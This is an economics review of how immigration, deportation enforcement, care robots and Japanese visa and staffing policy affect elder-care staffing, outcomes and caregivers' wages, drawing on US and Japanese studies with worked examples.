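Grabowski, Gruber and McGarry (2026), in *Immigration, the Long-Term Care Workforce, and Elder Outcomes in the US*, studied about 13,000 nursing homes in 307 metropolitan areas, using data from 2006 to 2018. Immigrants tend to move where jobs are plentiful, so simply comparing areas would confuse the effects of immigration with those of a strong economy. To separate the two, the economists used the immigration they could predict from where earlier immigrants had settled.

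Suppose a tenth of Haitian-born women in the United States lived in Miami in 2005 and a hundredth lived in Atlanta. If their number nationwide then grows by 50,000, the method predicts 5,000 more in Miami and 500 more in Atlanta, regardless of the local job market. Grabowski and colleagues added up such predictions for 70 groups of immigrants, giving more weight to groups that often work as nursing assistants. Economists call this a shift-share instrument.

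In the average area, a 10% increase in female immigrants meant about 6,600 more women. According to the main estimate, this raised the care each nursing home resident received by 0.8%, or almost two minutes a day. That adds up to about 100 hours a day across all the area's homes. Hours rose for both registered nurses and nursing assistants, so homes were not replacing nurses with cheaper staff. Even a 50% rise in female immigration would have filled only about 30% of the country's shortfall, which the economists put at 93,000 direct care workers in 2019.

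The estimates depend heavily on one choice. Staffing was already moving in different directions in different areas before immigration changed, so Grabowski and colleagues prefer estimates that allow each area its own trend. That is reasonable, but without the trends the effect on staffing disappears:

| Effect of 10% more female immigrants on | With area trends | Without area trends |
|---|---|---|
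| Care hours per resident | up 0.8% | no clear change |
| Index of harmful events, long-stay residents | down 0.01 standard deviations | no clear change |
| Hospital stays, long-stay residents | no clear change | down 0.8% |
| Deaths, long-stay residents | no clear change | down 0.4% |
| New patients who go home and stay well | up 1.1% | up 0.6% |

Only the last result, three to five more successful discharges per 1,000 new patients, holds up clearly in both columns. Immigration probably improved care, but it is uncertain whether it did so by adding hours.

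The extra hours also don't easily explain improvements this large. Earlier research found that 1% more staff improved residents' outcomes by 0.002 to 0.006 standard deviations, whereas these estimates imply about 0.012. Immigrants may have made the workforce better as well as larger. For example, almost all of the additional nursing assistants worked full-time, and residents may do better with staff who know them.

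### Labor-saving methods that homes already have

Short-staffed nursing homes have long had crude ways to save labor. They can strap residents into wheelchairs instead of having someone watch them, use catheters instead of taking them to the toilet, and use feeding tubes instead of spending half an hour feeding them with a spoon. They can also give residents sedatives to make them quieter. Grabowski and colleagues measured these practices because homes may use them to make up for missing staff.

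In the estimates with area trends, a 10% increase in female immigrants reduced the share of long-stay residents who were restrained daily by about 9%, from 17.5 per 1,000 to about 16. Inappropriate use of antipsychotic drugs fell by about 5%, from 97 residents per 1,000 to about 92. But catheter use rose by nearly 1%, although some of those catheters may have been medically justified.

Care homes may well find substitutes for scarce caregivers, but not necessarily robots or similar technology. Restraining residents with straps reduces staff hours only by making care worse, so those hours don't count as a saving.

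Economists Delia Furtado and Francesc Ortega found much larger effects using older data. UConn Today's *UConn Professor Examines Impacts of Immigration on Nursing Home Care* reports that 1,000 more immigrants in a local area reduced falls by 4%, pressure ulcers by 20% and the use of restraints by 33%. The number of US-born nursing home workers also rose. Furtado's explanation is that immigrants take informal home care jobs, so local workers who would otherwise do that work move into nursing homes, where they can get the required certificates more easily.

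### Fewer people in nursing homes

Immigration also affects how many people need a nursing home. Grabowski and colleagues found that a 10% increase in female immigrants reduced the number of residents by 0.4%, presumably because more people could get help at home. Butcher, Moran and Watson found a stronger effect between 1980 and 2000, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Immigrants keep us out of nursing homes* (2021). A rise of 10 percentage points in less-educated immigrants' share of the local labor force lowered the share of people aged 65 and over living in institutions by 1.5 points, or more than a quarter.

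Older people may live longer if they stay out of nursing homes. Grabowski, Gruber and McGarry estimate in *Is Immigration Good for Health?* that 25% more immigration would mean 5,000 fewer deaths a year among older Americans, largely because fewer of them would enter nursing homes. They also estimate that every 1,000 new immigrants add 142 foreign health workers. That seems high, since their nursing home study found that only about 17 in 1,000 immigrants work in nursing homes or home care. Most of the 142 would have to work in hospitals, clinics and other medical settings.

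### Less immigration, less help at home

The best evidence on losing migrant caregivers comes from Secure Communities, a federal program that checked the immigration status of everyone local police arrested. It began in 2008, covered every county by 2014, and led to more than 454,000 deportations. The federal government decided when the program would start in each county, and counties could not opt out. *Immigration Enforcement, the Supply of Home Care Workers* (Kreider and Werner, 2025) could therefore compare changes in areas the program reached early with changes in areas it reached later.

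The program shrank the home care workforce by 7.5%. In an area with 1,000 home care workers, that is a loss of 75 people, about 52 of them immigrants and 23 US-born. The drop in US-born workers suggests that they did not take over the immigrants' jobs. Brookings, summarizing other research, reports that the program lowered employment among US-born workers generally, as firms cut back and local spending weakened.

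The formula for residual demand treats the hours that domestic workers supply as independent of the number of migrants, but in these studies the two rose and fell together. An agency that loses its immigrant staff may have to turn away clients, and then it needs fewer local schedulers, supervisors and aides.

Kreider and Werner also found that, after the program arrived, people over 65 who had difficulty with everyday activities were 2.9 percentage points (5%) less likely to get any help at home. "Any help" includes help from relatives, so families did not fill the whole gap. Toshmatova (2022) found in *Are low-skilled immigration and coresidence substitutes?* that the program made single older people about 3.6% more likely to live with someone else, which suggests that families filled some of it.

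Low-income people on Medicaid lost the most. They were 10.5% less likely to get any help and 23.2% less likely to get help from someone outside the family. Kreider and Werner had predicted this because each state fixes the price it pays for Medicaid care. Suppose the state pays an agency $22 an hour and private clients pay $30. If immigrants leave and the next available worker costs $24 an hour, the agency loses $2 on every Medicaid hour, so it drops its Medicaid clients and keeps the private ones.

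These results are fairly convincing, but the comparison has weaknesses. Secure Communities started near the Mexican border and in counties with large Hispanic populations, and it spread during a deep recession. Kreider and Werner control for local economic conditions, but some states may have cut their Medicaid budgets just as the program arrived. They also did not measure whether agencies bought any technology.

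### Enforcement since 2025

The American government has since gone much further. In January 2025 it ended a policy that had protected health care facilities from immigration raids, according to KFF Health News. PHI reports that some caregivers have lost their permission to work and that many more are leaving formal jobs out of fear. By PHI's count, immigrants make up 57% of direct care workers in New York and 46% in Florida and California, so these states could lose the largest share of their caregivers.

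The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, projects that deportations could eliminate about 400,000 direct care jobs. The projection assumes that the pattern Kreider and Werner found will hold at a much larger scale, which it may not. Brookings has measured job losses across the whole economy. It estimates that 668,000 jobs disappeared in 86 cities where arrests surged, about 13 for each additional arrest, and that US-born workers would have held between 51,000 and 297,000 of them.

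The closest recent evidence comes from child care. New America's *The Impact of Increased ICE Activity on the Child Care Workforce* combines a monthly employment survey with arrest records from September 2023 to July 2025. More arrests reduced the number of foreign-born child care workers, mostly in centers and home-based services, while employment in private households grew. If caregivers for older people are making the same move, some of the care that agencies no longer provide is continuing in private homes. That would help families who can pay a caregiver directly, but probably few of those who depend on Medicaid.

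### Foreign caregivers and deaths in Japan

Evidence from Japan seems at first to show enormous benefits from migrant caregivers. Peng and Dai (2026), in *Do Foreign Care Workers Affect Native Health Outcomes?*, compared Japan's 47 prefectures from 2012 to 2023. They counted foreigners with the visa for nationally certified care workers as a share of all certified care workers. In prefectures where this share rose faster, deaths of Japanese people in care institutions rose less or fell more. One more foreigner per 1,000 certified workers went with 0.039 fewer deaths per 1,000 Japanese residents of the prefecture. (Peng and Dai sometimes give the share per 10,000 workers, but only "per 1,000" fits the national figures.)

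The foreign workers can't have caused a drop in deaths this large. Japan has about 1.94 million certified care workers, so one more foreigner per 1,000 workers means about 1,900 people. Japan has roughly 120 million citizens, so 0.039 fewer deaths per 1,000 citizens means about 4,600 fewer deaths a year. Each foreign caregiver would have to prevent more than two deaths a year, although care institutions have only about four residents for each certified worker.

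Part of the problem is that Peng and Dai divide deaths in care institutions by the whole population, not by the number of people living in them. The rate therefore falls if young families move into a prefecture, or if more old people die in hospital instead of in their care home. Foreign caregivers may simply have gone to places where these changes were happening.

Peng and Dai tried to deal with this by using the population share of foreigners from seven countries as an instrument. To check the method, they reran the analysis as if the foreign caregivers of 2023 had been present in 2016, before the visa existed. They should have found no effect, but they found an apparent reduction in deaths. Prefectures that would later attract foreign caregivers were evidently already different, and Peng and Dai accept that the causal effect is uncertain.

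Peng and Dai found no link between foreign certified workers and the number of certified workers per resident, but these foreigners were still well under 1% of certified workers, so a link would have been hard to detect. They nevertheless suggest that foreigners improve the quality of the workforce, because prefectures with a higher share of them also had a growing share of the people who pass the national care examination. But a prefecture's share of passes also rises if more people there take the examination, so it doesn't measure how good the workers are.

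### Farms, factories and patents

Studies of other industries have looked at machines as well as workers. At the end of 1964, the United States closed the Bracero program and shut out almost half a million Mexican seasonal farm workers, hoping to raise pay and employment for American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied heavily on the Mexican workers with states that had used few or none.

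Clemens and colleagues could not detect any effect on farm wages or employment. They could also reject the wage increase that standard theory predicts when technology stays the same, which suggests that poor data were not the only reason they found no effect. Farmers had switched to machines that needed less labor and to crops that needed less picking. In the best-known case, Californian tomato growers adopted, within a few years, a mechanical harvester that was already available.

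Ethan Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, studied the opposite shock in American factories. In the 1980s and early 1990s, immigration increased the supply of workers without a high school diploma much more in some cities than in others. Lewis found that factories automated more slowly where more of these workers lived, although factories across the cities had started with similar plans to automate.

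Immigration can affect which machines people invent. In the 1990s and 2000s, Germany assigned ethnic Germans arriving from the former Soviet Union to particular regions, so they could not all move to where the jobs were. In *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation*, Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024) found that regions that received more of these immigrants produced fewer automation patents. The effect was mainly in industries with many low-skilled workers and was strongest about two years after the immigrants arrived.

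All this suggests that machines and less-skilled workers are substitutes on farms and in factories. But Basso, Peri and Rahman (2020), who studied how technology affects immigration in *Computerization and Immigration*, found that American areas where computers took over more routine work attracted more immigrants, who increasingly worked in manual service jobs. Automating an insurance company's paperwork doesn't reduce the need for cleaners or caregivers, and the company's better-paid employees may hire more of them. So automation in the rest of the economy could bring more migrants into elder care even if care robots replaced some caregivers.

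### Why care differs from a tomato harvest

Scarcity can lead to automation only if a suitable machine exists. The tomato harvester did the main job, picking. By the earlier estimate, current care machines save about 4% of a nursing home's hours, so a home that loses a tenth of its staff hours could use them to recover well under half of the loss. Home care agencies, which lost workers under Secure Communities, have even fewer useful machines.

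Farmers could also change crops. The nearest equivalent for a care provider is to admit people who need less help and leave the others to their families. The shortage then looks smaller in the provider's accounts, although the people it turns away still face it.

The provider also has to be able to afford the machine, and fixed public prices can prevent that. In the earlier example, a home buys the $6 sensor once an aide's night check costs $7. But if the public program pays only $5.50 a check, the home loses money either way and will probably check less often. A labor shortage can therefore cause a care provider to ration care where a factory would automate.

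Finally, staffing rules have to let providers use the staff time that machines save. In 2024 the American government required nursing homes to provide about three and a half hours of care per resident per day, with a registered nurse always present. Hours saved by a machine don't count towards such a minimum. A home below it has to hire people or ask for an exemption, as more than half of California's nursing homes did after the state raised its own minimum in 2018. President Trump repealed the federal requirements in December 2025, according to California Health Report's *How ICE Raids Are Affecting California’s Older Adults* (2026). American nursing homes are now freer to replace staff with machines, or to leave posts empty without automating the work.

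The balance could shift as machines improve. The home care data on Secure Communities end in 2014, when far fewer care machines were on the market, and a shortage of workers may take years to lead to new ones. Britain's closure of overseas recruitment for care jobs could offer a more recent test if researchers count machines as well as staff.

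## Effects on caregivers' wages

No study appears to have measured how care automation affects migrant caregivers' wages. The closest evidence comes from Japanese nursing homes, where one estimate suggests that robots lowered nurses' monthly pay by about a fifth and left care workers' pay roughly unchanged. That estimate doesn't separate migrants from other staff, and nurses' pay may have fallen only because they worked fewer hours. Research on foreign nurses in the United States is also slightly relevant, because hiring abroad is another way to ease a staff shortage.

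### How machines could change pay

A machine that lets a caregiver look after more people makes each hour of her work worth more to her employer. In most industries this tends to raise pay, because firms compete for workers who now earn them more money.

Machines can also make the job less unpleasant, which tends to lower pay. Employers usually have to pay extra for work that people dislike, a premium economists call a compensating differential. Suppose a care home has to offer $3,000 a month to fill a job with heavy lifting, and people would do the same job without the lifting for $2,900. A hoist could then eventually lower the pay by $100. Most recruits would be no worse off, since the $100 only made up for the strain of lifting. But a caregiver who never minded the lifting would be $100 a month worse off.

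Automation could also hold down caregivers' wages by reducing vacancies. A care home that can't fill its night shifts may offer a bonus to anyone who takes them, but it no longer needs to if sensors let it manage with the staff it has. Pay may then rise more slowly than it otherwise would, even if no employer cuts it.

Automation could raise or lower caregivers' bargaining power. Multilingual software and lifts make experienced staff easier to replace, but a caregiver becomes harder to replace if no one else on the ward can operate the sensors.

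### What a fixed fee does to the gains

Suppose a home has 50 residents and the public insurer pays it $4,000 a month for each, or $200,000 in total. Food, the building and other costs take $80,000. The remaining $120,000 pays 40 caregivers $3,000 each. The home then rents machines for $2,000 a month, and they save 5% of the caregivers' time. The most it can now pay depends on how it uses that time:

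| Use of the saved time | Caregivers | Money for their pay | Pay per caregiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 40 | $120,000 | $3,000 |
| More time with each resident | 40 | $118,000 | $2,950 |
| Two caregivers leave and the home doesn't replace them | 38 | $118,000 | $3,105 |
| Two more residents | 40 | $122,800 | $3,070 |

The care home gets $4,000 per resident however good the care is, so unlike a hotel, it can't charge more for better service. Residents would probably like it best if the home used the time saved by automation to improve their care, but that would leave slightly less money for wages. Pay can rise most if the home employs fewer caregivers. Taking in two more residents would raise both pay and the amount of care, but most Japanese nursing homes are nearly full.

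Japanese managers can set their staff's wages, as Eggleston and colleagues point out, but they have to fund any raise from care fees unless the government adds money, as Japan's does through wage supplements. Caregivers' pay therefore probably depends more on government spending than on how much work each caregiver does.

### Nurses' pay in Japanese homes with robots

In the 2021 version of their study, Eggleston and colleagues estimated how robots affected pay as well as staffing, again using the prefectures' subsidy plans as an instrument. The table shows their estimates converted from log points to percentages.

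| Pay | Ordinary estimate | Instrumented estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular nurses, monthly | −1% | −20% | −29% to −10% |
| Regular care workers, monthly | −1% | −3% | −12% to +7% |
| Non-regular care workers, hourly | −1% | −6% | −15% to +4% |
| Managers, monthly | 0% | +20% | −4% to +50% |

Only the instrumented estimate for nurses is clearly different from zero. The paper reports it as a 22% fall in wages, but that figure is in log points and equals a fall of about 20%. Regular nurses earned about ¥346,000 a month on average, so a fall of that size would lower their average monthly pay by about ¥69,000.

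The abstract of the 2021 version mentions this result, but the abstract and main text of the May 2026 version do not. Both versions report that robots lowered monthly pay by 0.269 log points, or about 24%, for regular and non-regular nurses together, though the 2026 version gives this figure in an appendix table. Eggleston and colleagues do not explain why they made the result much less prominent.

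The researchers attribute the fall in regular nurses' pay to lighter work. Monitoring devices may have reduced these nurses' night shifts, which pay extra, or made it easier for them to work part-time while keeping their regular contracts. In either case, pay for an hour of the same work might not have changed. The researchers couldn't check this because the survey didn't record hours. It did record who worked full-time, but they don't list this among their controls. Repeating the estimate for full-time nurses alone would be an easy way to test the part-time explanation.

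Fewer night shifts seem unlikely to account for the whole ¥69,000 fall. If a nurse gets an extra ¥10,000 for each night, she would have to give up about seven nights a month to lose that much. The long-stay homes in the sample had about four regular nurses each, so even with one on duty every night, each nurse would work only about seven nights a month. Regular nurses would therefore have had to stop working nights almost entirely, yet hardly any providers with monitoring devices had reduced their night staff even by 2025.

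The doubts about the instrument used for the staffing estimates also apply to the wage estimates. Considered separately, transfer aids appear to halve regular nurses' pay, which is hard to believe. But the wage result is more stable than the staffing result. Once the researchers control for prefecture traits, the estimated fall in pay for all nurses stays between 24% and 27% whichever other controls they use, while the staffing estimates change from negative to positive.

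In the 2021 version, robots also appeared to cut wages as a share of a home's revenue by 7.7 percentage points, which fits poorly with the other results. If wages were 65% of revenue, the home would have to cut its payroll by about 12%. Lower pay for five regular nurses out of 80 staff could account for only a small part of that, and the same study found that homes with robots had more staff. The 2026 version omits this estimate.

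For migrants, the estimate for care workers probably matters more than the one for nurses, because most migrants in Japanese nursing homes do care work. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that care workers' pay hardly fell because it was already close to the legal minimum. That is plausible for hourly workers, who earned ¥965 on average when the minimum was ¥902. But regular care workers earned well above the minimum, at about ¥281,000 a month, or roughly ¥1,600 an hour for a 40-hour week. Either robots had little effect on their pay, or the study was too imprecise to detect a modest change.

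### Does aging protect wages from robots?

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that robots that countries develop and adopt because of aging "will never reduce wages". This result comes from a theoretical model in which industrial robots replace middle-aged manual workers. It is based on a different comparison from the estimate for Japanese nurses, so it does not necessarily contradict that estimate.

As a much simplified example, suppose again that an aide makes four night checks an hour and a sensor costs $6 a check. The sensor is worth buying only if aides earn more than $24 an hour. If aging creates a shortage of aides that pushes their wage from $20 to $28, homes install sensors and need fewer aides, so the wage falls. It can't fall below $24, because homes would then stop using sensors and hire aides again. Aging and the sensors together therefore raise the wage from $20 to at least $24, but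 without the sensors it would be $28.

In an aging country, robots can leave workers earning less than they would have without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo say that automation on its own can lower or raise wages. The Japanese study compares care homes that have robots with care homes that don't, and both face the same aging population, so lower pay in the homes with robots would not refute the theory.

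Subsidies make the theory even less reassuring. If the government pays half the price of the sensor, the sensor costs the home $3 a check and is worth buying whenever aides earn more than $12. Homes would install it even without a shortage, and the wage could fall below the original $20. In 2017, Japanese prefectures typically covered half the price of a care robot, up to a limit. The instrumented estimates measure the effect of the robots that homes bought because of these subsidies, not because of aging.

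Eggleston and colleagues nevertheless cite the theory in their 2026 appendix as a reason to think nurses earned less because they worked fewer nights. The subsidies make this a weak reason, and only data on hours can settle the question.

The theory is also less reassuring for countries that import care robots. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, wages and employment can fall in a country whose firms adopt robots because the technology has advanced elsewhere. A country with a younger population could face these losses if it bought cheap Japanese or Chinese care robots.

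### Foreign nurses and pay in the United States

Studies of American nurses have found little sign that immigration holds wages down, although one might expect both immigration and machines to do so because they can ease a staff shortage.

Cortés and Pan (2014), in *Foreign Nurse Importation to the United States and the Supply of Native Registered Nurses*, compared changes in the number of foreign-born and US-born nurses across cities from 1980 to 2010. Like Grabowski and colleagues, they used a shift-share instrument, which they based on where other highly skilled immigrants had settled earlier. For every foreign nurse who came to a city, one to two fewer US-born nurses were working there ten years later. The estimated effects on US-born nurses' wages, however, were small, positive and statistically insignificant.

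At first sight, it is puzzling that foreign nurses replaced US-born nurses without wages falling, because people don't usually leave an occupation that pays as well as before. Some US-born nurses seem to have changed occupation, and other US-born people seem never to have trained as nurses. US-born nurses didn't become unemployed or move to other cities in noticeable numbers. Where each foreign nurse replaced at least one US-born nurse, the total supply of nurses didn't grow, which would help explain why wages didn't fall, but something other than lower pay must still have discouraged US-born people from nursing.

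Cortés and Pan think working conditions may have been the cause. Employers who can recruit abroad have less reason to improve conditions, and wage data don't capture such changes. In California, US-born nurses in counties with more newly arrived foreign nurses were less satisfied with teamwork and support from other nurses, while foreign nurses there were more satisfied. A shortage of nursing school places could also have contributed, if the supply of foreign nurses made states less willing to add more.

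Wages may also have stayed steady because hospitals have considerable power to set pay. Cortés and Pan cite a study of hospitals for military veterans, which found that raising pay by 10% brought in only about 1% more nurses in the short run. Such an employer gains little by offering more, since it would have to raise pay for all its existing nurses to attract very few new ones. If care homes have similar power, they could keep much of the money they save by using machines.

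More recent findings differ on jobs but not on wages. *Do foreign-educated nurses displace native-educated nurses* (2020) measured the immediate and slower responses to new arrivals separately and found no significant effect on the employment of US nurses in either case. The University of Illinois, which publicized the study, presents it as evidence against the claim that foreign nurses cause unemployment and lower wages. Definitions could explain some of the disagreement, since the earlier study's main analysis defined foreign nurses by country of birth and the 2020 study defined them by country of training. Earlier studies of foreign-trained nurses also found little or no effect on wages.

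All these studies concern registered nurses, who need a license that takes years to obtain. Aides are easier to replace, so immigration might affect their wages more. But aides' pay can't fall far where it is already close to the legal minimum, or rise far where Medicaid fixes the fee. A large change in demand for migrant aides, from automation or another cause, might therefore affect vacancies and hours more than hourly pay. American farm wages also showed no detectable rise when the Bracero program ended, though farmers could mechanize.

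### Why migrants may gain less than citizens

A tied visa lets a migrant work only for the employer who sponsored her, or makes changing employers slow and risky. This makes it harder for her to bargain for higher wages when machines make her work more valuable.

Suppose an hour of a citizen caregiver's work is worth $24 to the home that employs her, and she could earn $20 at another home nearby. If she and her employer split the difference, she gets $22. A migrant on a tied visa does the same job, but if she quits, she must return to a country where she can earn $8 an hour, so splitting the difference gives her $16. Now suppose every home in town gets machines that make an hour of care worth $2 more, and homes competing for staff raise their offers by $2. The citizen's pay rises to $24, so she gets the whole gain. The migrant's alternative is still $8, so her pay rises to $17 and she gets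 half the gain.

Recruitment debt makes this worse. Many migrants borrow to pay an agency, a language school and the airfare before they earn anything. A woman who owes $6,000 and could earn $400 a month at home would need 15 months of full pay there to clear the debt, even without interest. She can't risk losing her job over a raise, and her employer may know it. If she could get only a quarter of the difference instead of half, she would earn $12 before the machines arrived and $12.50 afterwards.

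Equal-pay laws can narrow these gaps if the authorities enforce them. When employers must pay migrants the same as citizens for the same job, a raise for citizens also raises migrants' pay. But these laws don't help where nearly all the staff are migrants on tied visas, because there are few better-paid citizens whose wages the employer must match.

Migrants may also lose more than citizens when machines make the work lighter. According to Cortés and Pan, US-born nurses are about half as likely as foreign-born nurses to do shift work. Foreign-born nurses earn about 15% more on average, and their location, education and type of job explain about two-thirds of the difference. If sensors reduced the number of night shifts, a nurse with small children might gladly accept slightly less money to sleep at home, but a migrant with a loan to repay and a family to support might well prefer the night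 shift, as the foreign caregivers at Shukoen did when poor written Japanese kept them off it.

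## Japan: robot subsidies, staffing rules and visa limits

Japan's government subsidizes care machines, sets minimum staffing for care homes and limits the number of migrants who may work in them. To set the limit on migrants, officials estimate the shortage of caregivers, then subtract the number they expect robots and software to save. For the five years to March 2029, they subtracted 47,100 caregivers, which lowers the limit whether or not the machines save that much labor.

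### Subsidies for machines

In 2013, the health and economy ministries began paying companies to develop care robots for selected tasks, such as lifting. A national robot strategy followed in 2015. Two of its goals for care, according to Eggleston and colleagues, were to raise the share of people who want to use robots in providing care from 60% to 80% and to reduce caregivers' risk of back pain, neither of which was a labor-saving target.

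Subsidies for buyers also began in 2015. Prefectures usually decided how many robots to subsidize each year and gave the money to the nursing homes that applied first. In 2017, a subsidy typically covered half the price of a robot, up to ¥100,000, which favored cheap devices. At the median prices buyers reported in 2025, such a subsidy would cover half the price of a monitoring device, about a fifth for a transfer aid and less than 4% for a bathing aid. That may be one reason monitoring devices spread much faster than hoists, although buyers are also much less likely to abandon monitoring devices.

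The government still helps with the cost of buying machines, according to the cabinet's January 2026 policy on foreign care workers. It also wants an advice center for care providers in every prefecture, and has set up an office that supports developers from research to sale. Since 2024, care providers that keep improving their work with technology can claim an extra fee. Unlike a one-time purchase subsidy, the fee continues for as long as the provider qualifies. This could help a home that uses the time saved to improve care, because it would otherwise have to pay for the machines out of an unchanged income.

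### Supplements for wages

Japan also adds money to care fees specifically for wages. In 2024, the government merged several of these supplements into one and raised the rate, aiming to raise base pay by 2.5% in the fiscal year that began that April and by 2.0% the next. Full-time care workers' average monthly earnings rose by 4.3%, or about ¥14,000, in fiscal 2024. For a home with 40 such workers, that increase comes to ¥6.7 million a year, enough to buy 14 transfer aids at the median price.

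If the supplements attract or keep more local staff, they raise *N* in the formula for residual demand and leave fewer openings for migrants. The share of care workers who left their jobs each year fell from 15.4% in fiscal 2019 to 12.4% in fiscal 2024, though the supplements may not be the only cause. There were still about four vacancies for every applicant in fiscal 2024, and at least two per applicant in every prefecture.

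Migrants already working in Japan gain from the supplements if their employers pay them like their colleagues. The law requires employers to pay foreigners on the visa for nationally certified care workers at least as much as a Japanese person in the same job, according to the Immigration Services Agency's list of visa conditions.

### Staffing rules

A care home already at the usual minimum of one care worker or nurse for every three residents can't cut staff even when machines save time. The 2024 revision of care fees therefore let some facilities that use technology run with fewer staff.

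Suppose a home with 60 residents is allowed to operate with 18 full-time staff instead of 20. That 10% cut matches the most work that current machines could plausibly save. If they save 4%, the home still has enough work for 19.2 people, so the 18 staff would have to work harder or give residents less time.

Most of the long-stay nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had far more staff than the law required, so a lower minimum would hardly affect them. It would matter more to homes close to the minimum and to companies planning new homes, which will recruit fewer people abroad if they expect to need 18 staff per home instead of 20.

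A law passed in 2026 also allows looser staffing rules in sparsely populated areas. *過疎地の介護「特定地域」基準案、75歳以上が1平方キロ5人未満など 市町村が訪問介護を委託する新事業も 厚労省* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the health ministry's draft criteria from November 9. They cover districts where care providers already receive extra fees for working in remote areas, and places with fewer than five people aged 75 or over per square kilometer. Municipalities there could also provide care themselves as local projects. About 912 of Japan's 1,741 municipalities could qualify at least in part, according to Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes the law.

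These criteria depend on population, not on a home's technology. They could reduce demand for migrants even without automation, because a home that is legally allowed to operate with fewer staff has less reason to recruit in Vietnam. But they could also preserve some migrant caregivers' jobs by keeping open rural homes that might otherwise close for lack of staff.

### The visa routes

Japan opened care work to migrants in stages, and several routes now coexist. The dates below come mostly from a March 2026 health ministry chart.

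| Route | Began | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade agreements with Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam | 2008 | Work and training, then the national care examination |
| Visa for nationally certified care workers | September 2017 | No limit on renewals; spouse and children may come |
| Technical Intern Training Program | November 2017 for care | Employment for Skill Development replaces it in April 2027 |
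| Specified Skilled Worker visa | April 2019 | Up to five years; normally no family |
| Employment for Skill Development | April 2027 | Three years of work and training |

The trade agreements never brought in many caregivers. The government allowed at most 300 candidates a year from each country. According to Kanagawa prefecture, 7,712 came between fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2023, with a peak of 773 in fiscal 2018. By comparison, the number of care workers on the Specified Skilled Worker visa grew by 26,332 in the year to March 2026, according to the Immigration Services Agency.

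Foreign students can get the visa for certified care workers by attending a Japanese care college for at least two years and qualifying. They can then stay for as long as they keep working in care. Trainees and other foreign caregivers can get the same visa by working for at least three years and passing the national examination.

Caregivers on the Specified Skilled Worker visa generally have to pass that examination to stay beyond five years, because care has no second tier of the visa, as the health ministry explained in 2024. Most other sectors have this tier, which has no limit on renewals and lets workers bring their families. The government has since begun to let caregivers who pass part of the examination stay longer.

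Employment for Skill Development will admit people with less training. They need basic Japanese to enter and must pass a skills test within a year. After three years, they should be ready for the Specified Skilled Worker visa, which could give them eight years in Japan altogether. Employers must appoint one instructor for every five trainees, so the time colleagues spend teaching offsets some of the trainees' work.

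For most of their first two years, trainees in care will not be able to change employers simply because they want to. In building cleaning, the limit is one year. The cabinet argues that residents, especially those with dementia, need familiar caregivers, and that trainees might otherwise leave rural homes for better-paid city jobs. Both concerns are real, but the rule also weakens trainees' bargaining power, as tied visas do.

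### How the government calculates the limit

Japan limits how many foreigners in each sector may hold the Specified Skilled Worker visa and, from 2027, how many may be in the training program. A paper for the government's expert panel on the two programs sets out the calculation. Officials estimate how many workers a sector will need in fiscal 2028 and subtract the number it is likely to have. The limit is this shortage minus the number of workers that productivity gains will make unnecessary and the number of extra workers employers can recruit in Japan.

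The government has done this calculation for care twice since 2024:

| Step | March 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers needed in fiscal 2028 | 2,359,000 | 2,357,300 |
| Care workers expected | 2,132,000 | 2,098,000 |
| Shortage | 227,000 | 259,300 |
| Saved by productivity gains | −47,000 | −47,100 |
| Extra recruits in Japan | −45,000 | −51,500 |
| Limit on migrants | 135,000 | 160,700 |

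The 2026 limit is higher partly because the expected workforce is smaller and partly because the limit now includes the training program. It provides 126,900 places for the Specified Skilled Worker visa, the only category the 2024 limit covered, and 33,800 for the training program. Jiji Press' *Japan to Accept Up to 1.23 M. Foreign Workers through FY 2028* reports that the government approved 1,231,900 places across 19 sectors. Care has 13% of them.

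The calculation is the formula for residual demand with workers in place of hours:

M = 2,357,300 × (1 − 0.02) − (2,098,000 + 51,500) ≈ 160,700

This calculation sets *a* at 2% and assumes that the amount of care demanded stays the same when machines save labor, so it leaves out any extra care that homes might provide with the time saved. The assumption makes machines and migrants substitutes regardless of the evidence. Each additional percentage point of labor saving removes about 23,600 places.

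The limits apply to how many foreigners live in Japan with each status at one time, not how many arrive. A caregiver frees a place by going home or by passing the national examination and changing visa.

### The productivity deduction

The number 47,100 is an assumption. In its figures for the panel, the Immigration Services Agency attributes it to robots and information technology, which officials expect to make care work about 2% more efficient by fiscal 2028. The cabinet used the same percentage in 2024. According to the agency's summary, the new limits across all sectors are based on greater productivity gains and more domestic recruitment than the old ones, but for care only the recruitment figure rose noticeably.

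Care is one of the sectors where officials expect machines to raise productivity the least. They assume larger gains in manufacturing (10.4%) and shipbuilding (17%). This fits Baumol's argument that productivity rises more slowly in care than in factories.

The cabinet's policy cites a 2024 survey as evidence that technology is in use: 70.1% of residential facilities used mattress sensors every day. The health ministry's 2025 survey found monitoring devices in only 47.2% of facilities, probably because the two surveys define facilities differently. About half of employers said technology had lightened the daytime workload, and 45% said it had lightened the nighttime workload. But the policy cites no measurement of hours saved.

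The government's assumed saving of 2% may be too high. The middle estimate of the saving for a nursing home that installs speech-to-text software, lifts and night monitoring is 4%, but many homes had some of this equipment before 2024, and home care agencies can use little of it. If half of all care work takes place in facilities, and half of these install all three systems by fiscal 2028, the saving across the sector is 1%. On those guesses, the government should have subtracted about 23,600 workers, half as many as it did.

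The deduction also counts all the saved time towards filling vacancies, although the health ministry wants part of it to go to residents and staff.

### The recruitment deduction

The second deduction looks harder to defend. The agency assumes that the care workforce, excluding trainees and people on the Specified Skilled Worker visa, will keep growing by about 10,000 a year, the rate the agency reports for the previous five years. Yet according to the cabinet's policy, the care workforce grew by an average of only about 5,000 a year between 2019 and 2023.

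That smaller figure appears to include migrants. Growth of 5,000 a year over four years is 20,000 people, and in that time the number of care workers on the Specified Skilled Worker visa rose from almost none to 28,400. Without them, the workforce would have shrunk by about 8,000. The agency could have based its figure on an earlier five-year period, but the more recent years are probably a better guide to 2028.

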